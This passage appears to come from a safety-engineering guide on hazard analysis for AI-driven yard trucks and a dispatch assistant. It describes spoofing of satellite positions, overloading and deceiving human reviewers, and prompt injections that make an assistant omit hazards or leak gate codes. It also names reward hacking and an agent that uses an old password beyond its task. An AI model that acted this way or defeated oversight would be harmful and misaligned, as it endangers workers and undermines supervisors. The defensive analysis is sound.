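The NIST taxonomy does not fill ATLAS's gap on memory faults. Kiribuchi and colleagues found no ATLAS entry for Rowhammer, an attack that causes such faults, and matched it to NIST's entry on model extraction. That entry might prompt an engineer to protect the model's weights from theft, but probably not to check whether someone could change them.

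The combination closes most of the gap for attackers who break into a computer. It is much weaker on attackers who only transmit or delay a signal without breaking in, because 12 of the 13 tactics in MITRE's *Tactics* concern preparing for, carrying out or exploiting an intrusion. Only Impact includes manipulating a physical process, and someone who spoofs satellite signals from outside the fence can skip the other 12. An engineer could file the attack under ESTM's Exploit via Radio Interfaces, but that entry mainly covers using radio to get into a system. For false signals and timing, the engineers will have to rely on the five questions.

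### False and late positions at the depot

Applied to the yard truck's positioning signal, the five questions give the following illustrative results.

| Question | What could happen | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| False? | Imitation signals shift a truck's position by 10 m | The truck applies the speed limit for the wrong part of the yard |
| Late? | Positions reach the fleet server four seconds late | The server shows moving trucks up to 16.7 m behind their real positions |
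| Missing? | A visiting lorry driver carries a jammer to avoid being tracked | Trucks stop, possibly across the fire lane |
| Replayed? | Someone rebroadcasts signals recorded elsewhere in the yard | A truck's position and clock are both wrong |
| Wrong source? | The server attaches truck 12's position to truck 21 | Both trucks appear in the wrong place |

The first row leads to a loss scenario in which the detector works correctly. Suppose trucks may drive at 15 km/h in the open yard but only 5 km/h near the docks, and the driving software chooses the limit from the satellite position. An attacker slowly shifts the reported position until a truck beside the docks appears to be in the open yard, and the truck speeds up to 15 km/h. A worker then steps out from behind a trailer 3 m ahead, and the detector registers the worker at once. At 5 km/h the truck would have stopped in 0.7 m, but at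 15 km/h it needs 4.1 m, so it hits the worker at about 2.6 m/s.

An analyst who started from Evade AI Model would find no evasion and would probably classify the collision as a braking problem. The engineers can reduce the risk by making the software apply the dock limit wherever the truck might be near the docks, allowing for the largest position error that its other checks would miss. A radio tag or magnetic strip at the entrance to the dock area would be better because it doesn't depend on satellites.

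In the second scenario, truck positions reach the fleet server late. Suppose a gate at a pedestrian crossing unlocks when the server shows no truck within 20 m. An attacker floods the wireless network and delays position messages by four seconds, so a truck that appears to be just over 20 m away is only about 3.3 m from the crossing. The gate unlocks, a person steps out, and the truck cannot stop in time even though it detects the person immediately. Ordinary network congestion could have the same result.

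The server can avoid this by refusing to use old positions. A truck that travels at 4.2 m/s and needs 4.1 m to stop must start braking within (20 − 4.1)/4.2, or about 3.8 seconds, of being 20 m away, so a position used with the 20 m rule can be no older than that. A limit of one second would leave a margin for wet ground and speeding. The server shouldn't calculate the age from the truck's time stamp, because the truck sets its clock by satellite and a spoofer could make an old message look new. Instead, the server can send each truck a random number and time the reply on its own clock. The truck must then take a fresh position reading and return it with the number in a signed reply. If any truck fails to reply within a second, the gate stays locked.

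## Attacks on operators and reviewers

The gate at the crossing can reject an old position report, but a stopped truck moves again as soon as the supervisor approves a restart. Safety arguments for AI systems often depend on a person to approve actions, watch for trouble, label training data or take over when the software can't continue. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) calls human review a "load-bearing premise" of AI governance. If the depot's engineers count on the supervisor to catch the detector's mistakes, they are using the supervisor as a safety barrier and need to know how that barrier could fail.

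Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure human oversight of AI*, argue that human oversight gives attackers a new target. They start from four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer must understand the system and the effects of intervening, have the power to intervene, control their own actions, and want the right outcome. An adversary who removes any one of these can disable oversight without attacking the model.

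### Human roles at the depot

| Role | Who does it | What an adversary could do | How the failure might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving | The supervisor restarts stopped trucks | Overload: cause so many needless stops that checks become hurried | Approvals get faster and refusals almost disappear |
| Monitoring | The supervisor watches a fleet map and incident summaries | Misleading display: feed the map or the summaries false information | The map and the cameras disagree |
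| Taking over | A remote driver steers a truck that cannot find a way out | False urgency: report an emergency so that the driver moves before looking | The driver acts before opening the second camera |
| Following instructions | The supervisor lifts a restriction when the yard manager calls | Impersonation: pose as the manager | The manager has no record of the call |
| Labelling | A contractor marks the people in new footage | Corrupted labels: supply wrong labels, or wrong suggestions that the contractor accepts | A second labeller disagrees with one batch far more than with others |

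An attack on a model can also be the first step of an attack on a person. If an AI dispatch assistant writes incident summaries for a supervisor, an instruction hidden in a delivery message could make it leave out a blocked walkway. The prompt injection causes the omission, but whether anyone gets hurt depends on what the supervisor does after reading the summary.

Corrupted labels take longer to cause harm. The wrong labels enter the next quarterly retraining, so the contractor's mistake may reach all 50 trucks weeks after it was easy to notice. Feedback has the same effect if the operator trains the detector on the supervisor's decisions, because each hurried approval then labels the lane as clear.

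### Four questions about each decision

For every human decision that the safety argument relies on, the engineers write down what the person sees, who can influence it, how long the person has to decide, and what happens if the person is wrong. The table gives example answers for two of the supervisor's decisions.

| Question | Approving a restart | Ordering a moving truck to stop |
|---|---|---|
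| What does the supervisor see? | Slightly delayed video from the front camera, with the detector's label "clear" or "person" | The fleet map, plus video if the supervisor opens it |
| Who can influence it? | Anyone who can place an object in front of a truck, interfere with the network or telephone the supervisor | Anyone who can falsify or delay positions, or set off other alarms |
| How long does the supervisor have? | 144 seconds on average in a normal shift | About a second, and the truck travels 7.1 m before the order takes effect |
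| What happens if the supervisor is wrong? | The truck moves towards a person, and only its own sensors and bumper switch can stop it | The truck continues until its own software brakes |

According to the first two answers for the restart, the engineers added the supervisor to catch the detector's errors, but the screen shows the supervisor the detector's label, including a false "clear" for someone in a patterned jacket. The supervisor's check would be more independent if the label appeared only after the supervisor had marked the lane as clear or blocked.

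The question about influence should include pressure on the operator or reviewer. Ditz and colleagues count bribery and coercion among the threats to oversight, but even without either, a bonus that depends on the number of trucks moved may compromise a supervisor's judgment.

Some arrangements fail these questions even without an adversary. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but can't in practice judge independently. Approval requests for AI agents often come close to this. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show the user a raw command on a single line, without explaining what it will do.

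### From 200 approvals to 2,000

Suppose the supervisor handles 200 approvals in an eight-hour shift, which allows an average of 144 seconds for each. If an attacker raises the number to 2,000, the average falls to about 14 seconds. These and the following figures are illustrative.

If a careful check takes 30 seconds, 200 checks fill 21% of the shift, but 2,000 would take almost 17 hours. A supervisor who kept checking carefully could clear 120 stops an hour. Under attack, each moving truck stops five times an hour, so 24 moving trucks would fully occupy the supervisor and the other 26 would stand waiting. The depot must therefore either leave about half its fleet idle or hurry the checks. A manager who doesn't know about the attack will probably press for hurried checks.

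Suppose a person is still in the truck's path at four of the normal 200 stops. The attacker's extra stops are all at empty lanes, so the number of dangerous stops remains four. If the supervisor misses 1% of them when checking carefully and 20% when hurried, the expected number of dangerous approvals rises from one every 25 shifts to four every five shifts, even if the detector works exactly as before. Dangerous stops also fall from one in 50 to one in 500 of those the supervisor sees, so almost every approval reinforces the impression that stops are harmless.

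The number of approvals is only a rough measure of workload. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that a patent application with three claims takes an examiner much less effort than one with 50. At the depot, ten trucks stopped in an empty lane may need less attention than one beside a crowded dock.

### Experiments on people who check machines

The 20% miss rate is invented, and experiments only partly help replace it with a measured one. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day of errands. Seven of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond its instructions.

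Thirty-four participants had to allow or deny every action. They allowed the seven excessive actions 40.3% of the time and took about eight seconds per decision. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed and many users might welcome. Excluding that call, they allowed 32.4%. For another 44 participants, a model approved routine actions and left them only ten requests to decide, including all seven excessive ones. They took about 12 seconds per decision and allowed the excessive actions 46.1% of the time. Seeing fewer requests didn't make people refuse more excessive actions, although the small difference between the groups may be chance. Participants in every group reported a strong sense of control, so the depot shouldn't rely on asking the supervisor whether the checks are going well.

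Yan's study didn't include an attacker, and the consequences were imaginary. Excessive actions made up more than a third of the requests, whereas a supervisor may see hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one. The study is good evidence that people approve actions they never asked for, but not of how quickly their checking gets worse as the workload grows.

Reports from real use point to such a deterioration. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user's settings approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative (some reports fall into both groups). Such reports can't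 give a failure rate, but they suggest the engineers should also watch for someone adding an "approve all" button to the supervisor's screen on a busy day.

A second line of research concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

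The drop is measured against correct suggestions, so it combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that separates the two. Participants were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice.

These results undermine the common practice of multiplying the detector's error rate by the supervisor's, which assumes that their errors are independent. Suppose the detector misses a person at 10% of dangerous stops, and a supervisor who sees only plain video misses 2%. If the errors were independent, both would miss the person at 0.2% of dangerous stops. But if seeing the word "clear" causes the supervisor to miss half the people the detector missed, both miss the person at 5% of dangerous stops, which is 25 times as many. Only the second calculation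 uses the supervisor's error rate for cases where the detector is wrong, which are the cases an attacker produces.

Labellers may have the same weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. If the depot's labelling tool needs one click to accept a suggestion but 12 to draw a box around a missed person, labellers will tend to leave such errors uncorrected.

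*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used domain experts on tasks that suited their work, whereas five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the outcome. Expertise doesn't guarantee protection, since the radiologists were experts too, but a trained supervisor who knows the yard might do better than Yan's volunteers.

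Supervising a machine can even help people avoid manipulation. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 participants completed web tasks that contained manipulative designs, half of them alone and half while watching a recording of an AI agent do the work. With the agent, they avoided the manipulation more often in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. Some of this improvement may be due to the agent's own caution. Participants also tended to stop the agent when it did something unexpected, even if they had not recognised the manipulation. However, they noticed fewer manipulations than when they worked alone, because they followed the agent's path and ignored the rest of the page. At the depot, a supervisor might watch the truck's planned route closely and overlook a person approaching from the side.

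*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, describes conflicting earlier findings on time pressure and suggests that its effect depends on the task. In a simulation, Turan (2026, *Oversight Has a Capacity*) shows that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make a system less safe. Nobody has yet measured how quickly reviewers of agents' actions tire, so the depot will have to measure its own supervisor's miss rate.

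### The xz Utils maintainer

The xz Utils backdoor is a well-documented case of pressure on a reviewer, though it did not involve an AI system. Lasse Collin maintained xz Utils, a set of compression tools used in many versions of Linux, as an unpaid hobby. From 2021, an account named Jia Tan sent him useful contributions. In 2022, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that he was too slow and urged him to hand over some control. Collin replied that his capacity was limited, partly for health reasons. Jia Tan later gained the right to publish releases, and two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on some servers.

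Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, disclosed the backdoor on 29 March 2024 after investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. Nobody has publicly established who controlled the accounts, though many investigators believe the accounts were coordinated.

The four questions fit the case well. Collin saw working code and what looked like complaints from independent users, and anyone with an email address could contribute either. He had no formal deadline, but the complaints made every delay look like a failure. If he trusted the wrong person, that person could publish software without a second reviewer. One case can't show how often such pressure occurs.

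### ATLAS and OWASP entries on deceiving people

ATLAS has a technique called Phishing, in which deceptive messages help an adversary get into a system. Its User Execution technique requires someone to open or run something, such as an unsafe model file. Both are reasons for the depot to protect the supervisor's account and computer, but in both the adversary uses a person to get into a computer. Someone who causes 1,800 needless stops doesn't have to log in to anything or persuade the supervisor to run a file.

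OWASP's list for agents comes closer. OWASP's announcement summarises the ninth entry, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09), as confident, polished explanations that misled operators into approving harmful actions. The security firm Zealynx, in *OWASP ASI09 Explained*, calls it the only one of the ten that names the human side as the attack surface. The entry would lead an engineer to examine the dispatch assistant's summaries, but the engineer might not apply it to restart approvals, because the pedestrian detector is not an agent and offers no explanations.

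PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09*, another vendor's guide, lists explicit human confirmation as a defence against this attack. This can help if it comes from a second person with separate evidence, but asking the same supervisor to confirm again adds to the workload that the attacker is trying to increase.

A hazard analysis needs to include how often a reviewer fails at a particular task and how far an adversary could raise that rate, but these entries give neither figure. A general catalogue couldn't give the figures for the depot, but it could prompt the engineer to ask for them. Even Ditz and colleagues, who examine oversight as a target, discuss denial of service only as an attack on computers and networks, although a flood of requests can also exhaust a person's attention. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), however, include approval fatigue as an opportunity for attackers in *Security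 Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. They used generative AI to draft their list of threats, so it is a source of possible causes rather than a record of attacks.

### Whether ordinary security practice is enough

Impersonation is largely an old social-engineering problem with established defences. The supervisor can call the yard manager back on a known number, and a personal login with a second factor makes it harder for someone else to approve restarts. Rules on conflicts of interest address bribery, and a safe way to report threats addresses coercion. Ditz and colleagues recommend both. In the xz case, requiring two people to approve each release might have helped, if the second person was independent of the first.

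The reply is much weaker for overload and misleading displays. Security training teaches people to spot a suspicious request, but every restart request in the flood comes from a real truck that has stopped. Training also can't give the supervisor more than 14 seconds per approval. No intruder appears in the access logs. The security team may treat the stops as a maintenance problem, while the maintenance team finds nothing wrong with the trucks.

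The depot has to deal with these attacks by changing the job. The engineers could limit approvals to 60 an hour, half of what a careful supervisor can manage. After that, trucks would wait until a second supervisor joined or someone walked over to look. A truck should also stay stopped if nobody answers its request. With these changes, a flood of requests would no longer make hurried approval the easiest way to keep working. An attacker could still stop much of the yard, and a stopped truck might block the fire lane, so the depot also needs a safe way to move trucks by hand.

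*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for reviewers and inserting known bad cases to see how many they catch. At the depot, an engineer could occasionally show the supervisor a recording of a person in front of a truck, with the approval button disconnected from the real trucks. If the supervisor caught all 60 such cases, the engineer could be about 95% confident that the miss rate was below 5%. Showing that it was below 1% would take about 300 cases, or 100 shifts at three cases a shift.

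Some of the recordings should carry a false "clear" label, and some should appear during the busiest hours, because performance with correct labels on a quiet morning is a poor guide to performance under attack. The engineers should record misses separately from overall accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a 20-trial experiment with lay participants, AI recommendations changed how much evidence people required before saying yes. A supervisor could similarly make fewer needless refusals and a larger number of dangerous approvals without changing the total number of errors.

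## Hazards that arise between components

The attacks described so far corrupt a model's output, a signal or a person's judgement. A truck can also injure someone without any such corruption. In an interaction hazard, every component meets its own specification, but the combination is unsafe.

Each ATLAS technique concerns one kind of target, so an engineer can check the detector, the planner and the dispatch assistant against every entry without considering what happens when one of them uses another's output. ATLAS case studies record combinations, but only as steps that an attacker or a red team has already taken. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, criticises two other common methods on similar grounds. Failure mode and effects analysis examines how each part could fail, so it misses failures that emerge only at the level of the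 system. Threat modelling is meant to protect a system from its surroundings, not to protect the surroundings from the system as safety analysis is.

An analyst using STPA considers components together because the method starts from a control action. To explain how braking could come too late, the analyst has to trace everything that contributes to the brake command, including the detector's output, the tracker's record, the planner's rules and any delay along the way.

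In hindsight, an unsafe combination of components usually means that somebody wrote a bad specification. But testing each component against its specification will not reveal the mistake, and it is often unclear which specification should change.

### Four patterns

Two components can each work correctly and still cause a collision if they interpret the same data differently. Suppose the detector measures distances from the lidar, which sits 2 m behind the truck's front bumper, while the planner treats them as distances from the bumper. (All depot figures in this section are illustrative.) At 15 km/h, the truck needs 4.1 m to stop. When the detector reports a person 5 m away, the planner brakes at once, which would leave 0.9 m to spare if the person were 5 m from the bumper. The person is only 3 m from the bumper, so the truck hits them at about 2.6 m/s.

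A shared dependency can defeat two safeguards at once. Suppose one language model assigns trailers to docks and a second copy of it checks the assignments. If both copies read the same delivery message, an injected instruction could mislead both. Even without an attacker, if the first copy misreads "dock 4 after the crew leaves", the second may well make the same mistake. The second copy therefore adds little protection. The depot's fixed rules are a more independent check because they use the dock crew's own record instead of the message.

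Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose the dispatch assistant can look up gate codes, read messages from haulage firms and send replies. An outsider could use prompt injection to make it put a gate code in its reply. This attack needs all three permissions, so an engineer who reviewed them one at a time, or even in pairs, would find nothing wrong. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, an attacker who controls an agent's decisions can misuse its tools without finding a flaw in the tools' code. The permissions may also be split among several agents that pass text to one another, and then no single agent's permission list shows the combination.

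Finally, a countermeasure can create a hazard. Suppose a filter checks every message to the trucks for forged commands and takes 1.5 seconds when the network is busy. If the supervisor's stop command goes through the filter, a truck at 15 km/h travels an extra 6.3 m before it starts to brake. The operator could give stop commands a separate path that checks only who sent them. This might make it easier for someone to stop trucks without permission, but that is usually less dangerous than a late stop. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) gives a software example in which output validation suppresses correct answers.

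### The Tempe accident

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

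The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It repeatedly changed her label between vehicle, bicycle and "other". The software normally predicted an object's path from its past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. After each change, it therefore treated the woman crossing the road as a new object with no history of movement.

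| Time before impact | How the software classified her | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path | None |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternately vehicle and "other" | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane | None |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 s | "Other" | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plan to steer around her |
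| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Emergency recognised, one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Wait ends, alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |

Uber had introduced the one-second wait, which it called action suppression, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent and needless manoeuvres. During the wait, the software did not brake while it verified the hazard or the test driver took over. It did not alert the driver when the wait began. She was looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before impact.

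The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its drivers as contributing factors. The NTSB also noted that people become worse at detecting an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer. Uber's design relied on the driver in an emergency, but the automation made her less likely to be watching.

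Besides imposing the wait, the software limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build up, and it would not brake hard merely to soften an unavoidable crash. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the wait began. If it had used all the braking it was allowed from then on, it would still have reached the point of impact at roughly 30–35 mph, instead of 39. With no limit on the build-up, braking at the permitted strength would have cut that speed to about 17 mph. These rough estimates ignore any delay in the brakes, but they suggest that removing the wait alone would have achieved little.

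The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between commands from two sources. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber later changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

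The Tempe crash was only partly due to interactions between components. The software could not anticipate pedestrians outside crosswalks, which was a serious weakness in itself, and the rules on past positions, waiting and braking then left the car with almost no way to compensate.

### The San Francisco accident

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The most detailed technical account is by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, so it is the company's evidence and not an official investigation. Cruise filed a redacted copy with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

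The taxi began braking 0.25 seconds before impact because its braking software detected something in the space ahead. The collision software, however, used object-tracking data to work out where the impact had occurred. The taxi's body blocked most of the lidar's view of the woman, leaving only a raised leg visible towards the next lane. The collision software therefore recorded a side impact, although the braking software had just responded to something in front.

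After a side impact, the software was meant to pull over to the outermost lane, which would normally get a damaged car out of traffic. After a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map, so the software looked for another place to stop. Exponent found no hardware or software faults that contributed to the accident.

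Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, calculates that the taxi moved off again about one-twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected when it was already pulling over. He argues that the car should at least have needed their approval before moving, because its recent data indicated that it had probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her. The car finally stopped because a mismatch in wheel speeds put it into a restricted mode, but it had not recognized that someone was underneath. Without the mismatch, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

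Before the first collision, the software compared the taxi's path with those of the other car and the pedestrian, but it did not check whether the other car and the pedestrian might hit each other.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the US road-safety regulator's brief closing summary, describes a recall of software on 950 vehicles because the software could make a vehicle pull over after a collision when it should stay still. Cruise told the regulator that the updated software would have kept the taxi stationary, but the summary reports no independent test of that claim.

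### Links that a catalogue would have prompted

ATLAS did not exist in 2018, so the comparison below uses current catalogue entries.

| Link in the accident | Would a catalogue prompt it? | A control-loop question that leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe: software mislabels a pedestrian | Partly, through Evade AI Model, which assumes an attacker | Why might the software not brake for a person? |
| Tempe: a new label erases past positions | No | Why might a predicted path be wrong? |
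| Tempe: software waits before braking | No | What could delay braking after it recognises danger? |
| Tempe: Volvo's braking is off | Partly, through Inhibit Response Function, if an attacker turned it off | What happens if two systems command the brakes? |
| San Francisco: collision software relies on incomplete tracking | No | Why might it put the impact in the wrong place? |
| San Francisco: map mislabels the lane edge | Partly, through AI Supply Chain Compromise, if someone tampered with the map | Why might the car leave a safe stopping place? |
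| San Francisco: car pulls over with a person underneath | No | When would pulling over be unsafe? |

Hindsight makes these questions look easier than they were, but the danger at Tempe was foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its test drivers reported occasionally meeting pedestrians who crossed away from intersections. The San Francisco collision was much stranger, and Koopman reports that Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" about tracking a pedestrian through it. But an analyst could have found the hazard without imagining that collision, because asking when pulling over would be unsafe leads quickly to the case of a person under the car, however they got there.

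### Scoring frameworks for multi-agent systems

Multi-agent systems have many such connections, because the agents share memory, pass instructions to one another and use one another's tools. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security and governance frameworks against threats to these systems. A generative model drafted about 1,700 candidate threats from a technical description of multi-agent systems. The researchers organised these into 193 main items in nine categories and rated each framework on every item, using a three-point scale.

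OWASP's agent security work had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. The frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism, averaging 1.231, and data leakage, averaging 1.340. The expected average was at least 2. Five items were not covered by any framework.

OWASP's 65.3% seems to contradict the paper's statement that no framework achieved majority coverage of any category. If the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is a share of the maximum, 65.3% means an average score of 1.96, and a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. Rescaled so that no coverage counts as 0%, OWASP's result would be about 48%.

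The list of threats is a bigger weakness. One certified professional did the initial review of the model's output, and the literature survey of individual threats was unfinished. The prompts also required the model to explain how each threat differed from those NIST and others had documented, which tends to make existing frameworks look incomplete. One item describes two agents that show three and four tools, then refers to a combined sequence of eleven without explaining the other four.

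The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which framework to choose, but some items describe interaction hazards. In one, a system approves requests automatically after a time limit, while several reviewers each assume somebody else is checking. An engineer who examined the time limit and the reviewers separately might find nothing wrong with either.

### Choosing which combinations to examine

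A system with *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. Eight components form 28 pairs and 56 triples, which are too many to examine carefully. Engineers should keep only the combinations whose components share data, a resource or authority over the same action.

At the depot, the eight components might be the detector, tracker, planner, positioning software, brake controller, dispatch assistant, fleet server and supervisor's console.

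| What they share | Type | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Records of nearby objects | Data | Detector, tracker, planner |
| Truck positions | Data | Positioning software, planner, fleet server |
| Jobs and dock status | Data | Dispatch assistant, planner, fleet server |
| Wireless network | Resource | Planner, fleet server, supervisor's console |
| Stopping and restarting a truck | Authority | Planner, brake controller, supervisor's console |

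Each row gives one triple and three pairs. After removing repeated pairs, the engineers have 12 pairs and five triples, or 17 combinations instead of 84. They can then work through the table row by row:

1. Ask the designer of each component, separately, what the shared item means, how old it may be and what the component does if it is missing. Compare the answers.
2. Look for one fault, message or outage that would disable two safeguards.
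3. List what each component may read, change and send, and consider what an outsider could achieve by combining these permissions.
4. For each safeguard, find out what it can delay, block or switch off.
5. For each problem, identify the control action that would become unsafe and test the real components together.

The rule works only if the engineers notice what the components share. A table of software connections for the Tempe car would have missed the radar frequencies. The table should also list any physical space, power, clocks, training data or base model that components share. The rule also misses chains in which one component affects another through a third, so the engineers should still trace each control action back to its inputs.

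Adding a safeguard means repeating the analysis. When Hong and colleagues did this after adding a monitoring dashboard to an app that recommends hiking trails, they found that nothing ensured anyone would look at the dashboard regularly. They also used a language model to suggest 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50 with human supervision. Generating the suggestions took a few minutes and cost less than $2, so a model can cheaply widen the search. But their example does not show how many hazards the model missed, and people still had to judge which suggestions mattered.

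### The dispatch assistant and the planner

Applying the four patterns to the dispatch assistant and the planner might give the following results.

| Pattern | Dispatch assistant | Planner | Possible result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different assumptions | Marks a dock "free" when it has no booking | Reverses into a free dock without asking the crew | A truck reverses towards people cleaning the dock | Record "no booking" and "nobody present" separately |
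| Shared dependency | Chooses a dock, then confirms the choice on request | Treats the confirmation as a second check | One misread message passes both checks | Get confirmation from the dock crew |
| Combined permissions | Raises a job's priority when a haulier writes "urgent" | Lets urgent jobs take a shortcut across a walkway | A haulier's message sends a truck across the walkway | Never let priority open a restricted route |
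| Harmful countermeasure | Receives nothing while a filter holds a suspicious message for review | Continues with its last job | A warning about people on the dock arrives too late | Pause the affected job while the filter holds the message |

In the first row, a rule that rejects docks marked as occupied would not help if the crew marks a dock only while unloading. In the third row, the haulier may be honest, and "urgent" is ordinary information rather than an injected instruction, so a prompt-injection filter would correctly let it through.

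The engineers can test the pair by connecting the real assistant and planner to a simulated yard and replaying a month of delivery messages. They should cancel jobs, delay messages and trigger the filter just as a truck begins to reverse, then check whether the truck ever enters a dock with simulated people in it. They should use the real assistant even though a stand-in would be easier, because whoever writes the stand-in has to decide what "free" means and may make the same assumption as the planner's designer.

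## Failures that need no attacker

The dispatch assistant, the planner and the detector can each fail without an attacker. Falling snow can hide a worker from the pedestrian detector, just as a patterned jacket can. ATLAS covers the jacket under Evade AI Model but has no entry for the snow.

This follows from how security researchers describe threats. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) includes the adversary's goals in a threat model, and ATLAS tactics are such goals. Snow has no goal, so no tactic fits it. An engineer who files the missed worker under Evade AI Model anyway will estimate the likelihood by asking who would want to hide from a truck, and may choose a remedy such as stricter checks at the gate. Neither the estimate nor the remedy helps with snow, which can affect all 50 trucks on the same morning.

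### Five kinds of failure

A model may receive inputs unlike its training data. Training reduces its errors on the examples supplied but does not directly limit what it does with other inputs. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes racing drones that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily outperformed the drones.

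A model can also become less accurate while its weights stay the same, because the world changes (researchers call this concept drift). Suppose the detector misses 1% of people, and new work clothes and scratched lenses raise that rate by a tenth each week. After 13 weeks it is 3.5%. An engineer who checks 500 labelled people a week and compares each result with the previous week's would expect five misses at first and 5.5 a week later, a difference too small to notice. Comparing with the original result would reveal the problem, because after 13 weeks the expected number of misses is 17.

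Some false outputs come with high confidence. A language model writes by choosing likely continuations, and a false sentence can be as likely as a true one. Many classifiers convert raw scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. With two classes, these probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 8 for "no person" and 2 for "person" gives 1/(1 + *e*⁻⁶), or 99.8%, for "no person", even if the image resembles nothing in the training data. A confidence threshold is therefore unreliable for flagging unfamiliar scenes.

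A model may satisfy its objective in a way its designers did not intend. When the objective is a training reward, this is called reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes an old example in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course.

An agent may exceed its assigned scope. It chooses its own steps, so when the permitted ones don't work, it may take others that its access allows. Its final answer can still be correct, so anyone who checks only answers will miss the failure.

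| Failure | Example at the depot | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs unlike the training data | The first snow of winter hides workers | Misses cluster on certain days or in certain places |
| Slow degradation | New work clothes differ from those in old footage | The miss rate rises against a fixed baseline |
| Confident false output | The dispatch assistant reports a dock booking that no haulier made | An independent record contradicts the output |
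| Objective satisfied in an unintended way | An assistant trained to cut waiting times marks trailers as delivered too early | Recorded waiting times fall, but the yard is as crowded as before |
| Agent exceeds its scope | While looking for a missing trailer, the assistant opens a haulier's booking system with a password from an old message | Access logs show systems that the task did not require |

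### Microsoft's 2019 list

Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, tried to put attacks and unaided failures into one scheme. The researchers, from Microsoft and Harvard, listed 11 intentional failures, which an active adversary causes, and six unintentional ones, in which the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The six are:

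- reward hacking
- side effects, where a system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal
- distributional shifts, where a system cannot adapt to conditions that differ from those in testing
- natural adversarial examples, which are rare ordinary inputs that resemble attacks
- common corruptions, such as tilted or noisy images
- incomplete testing

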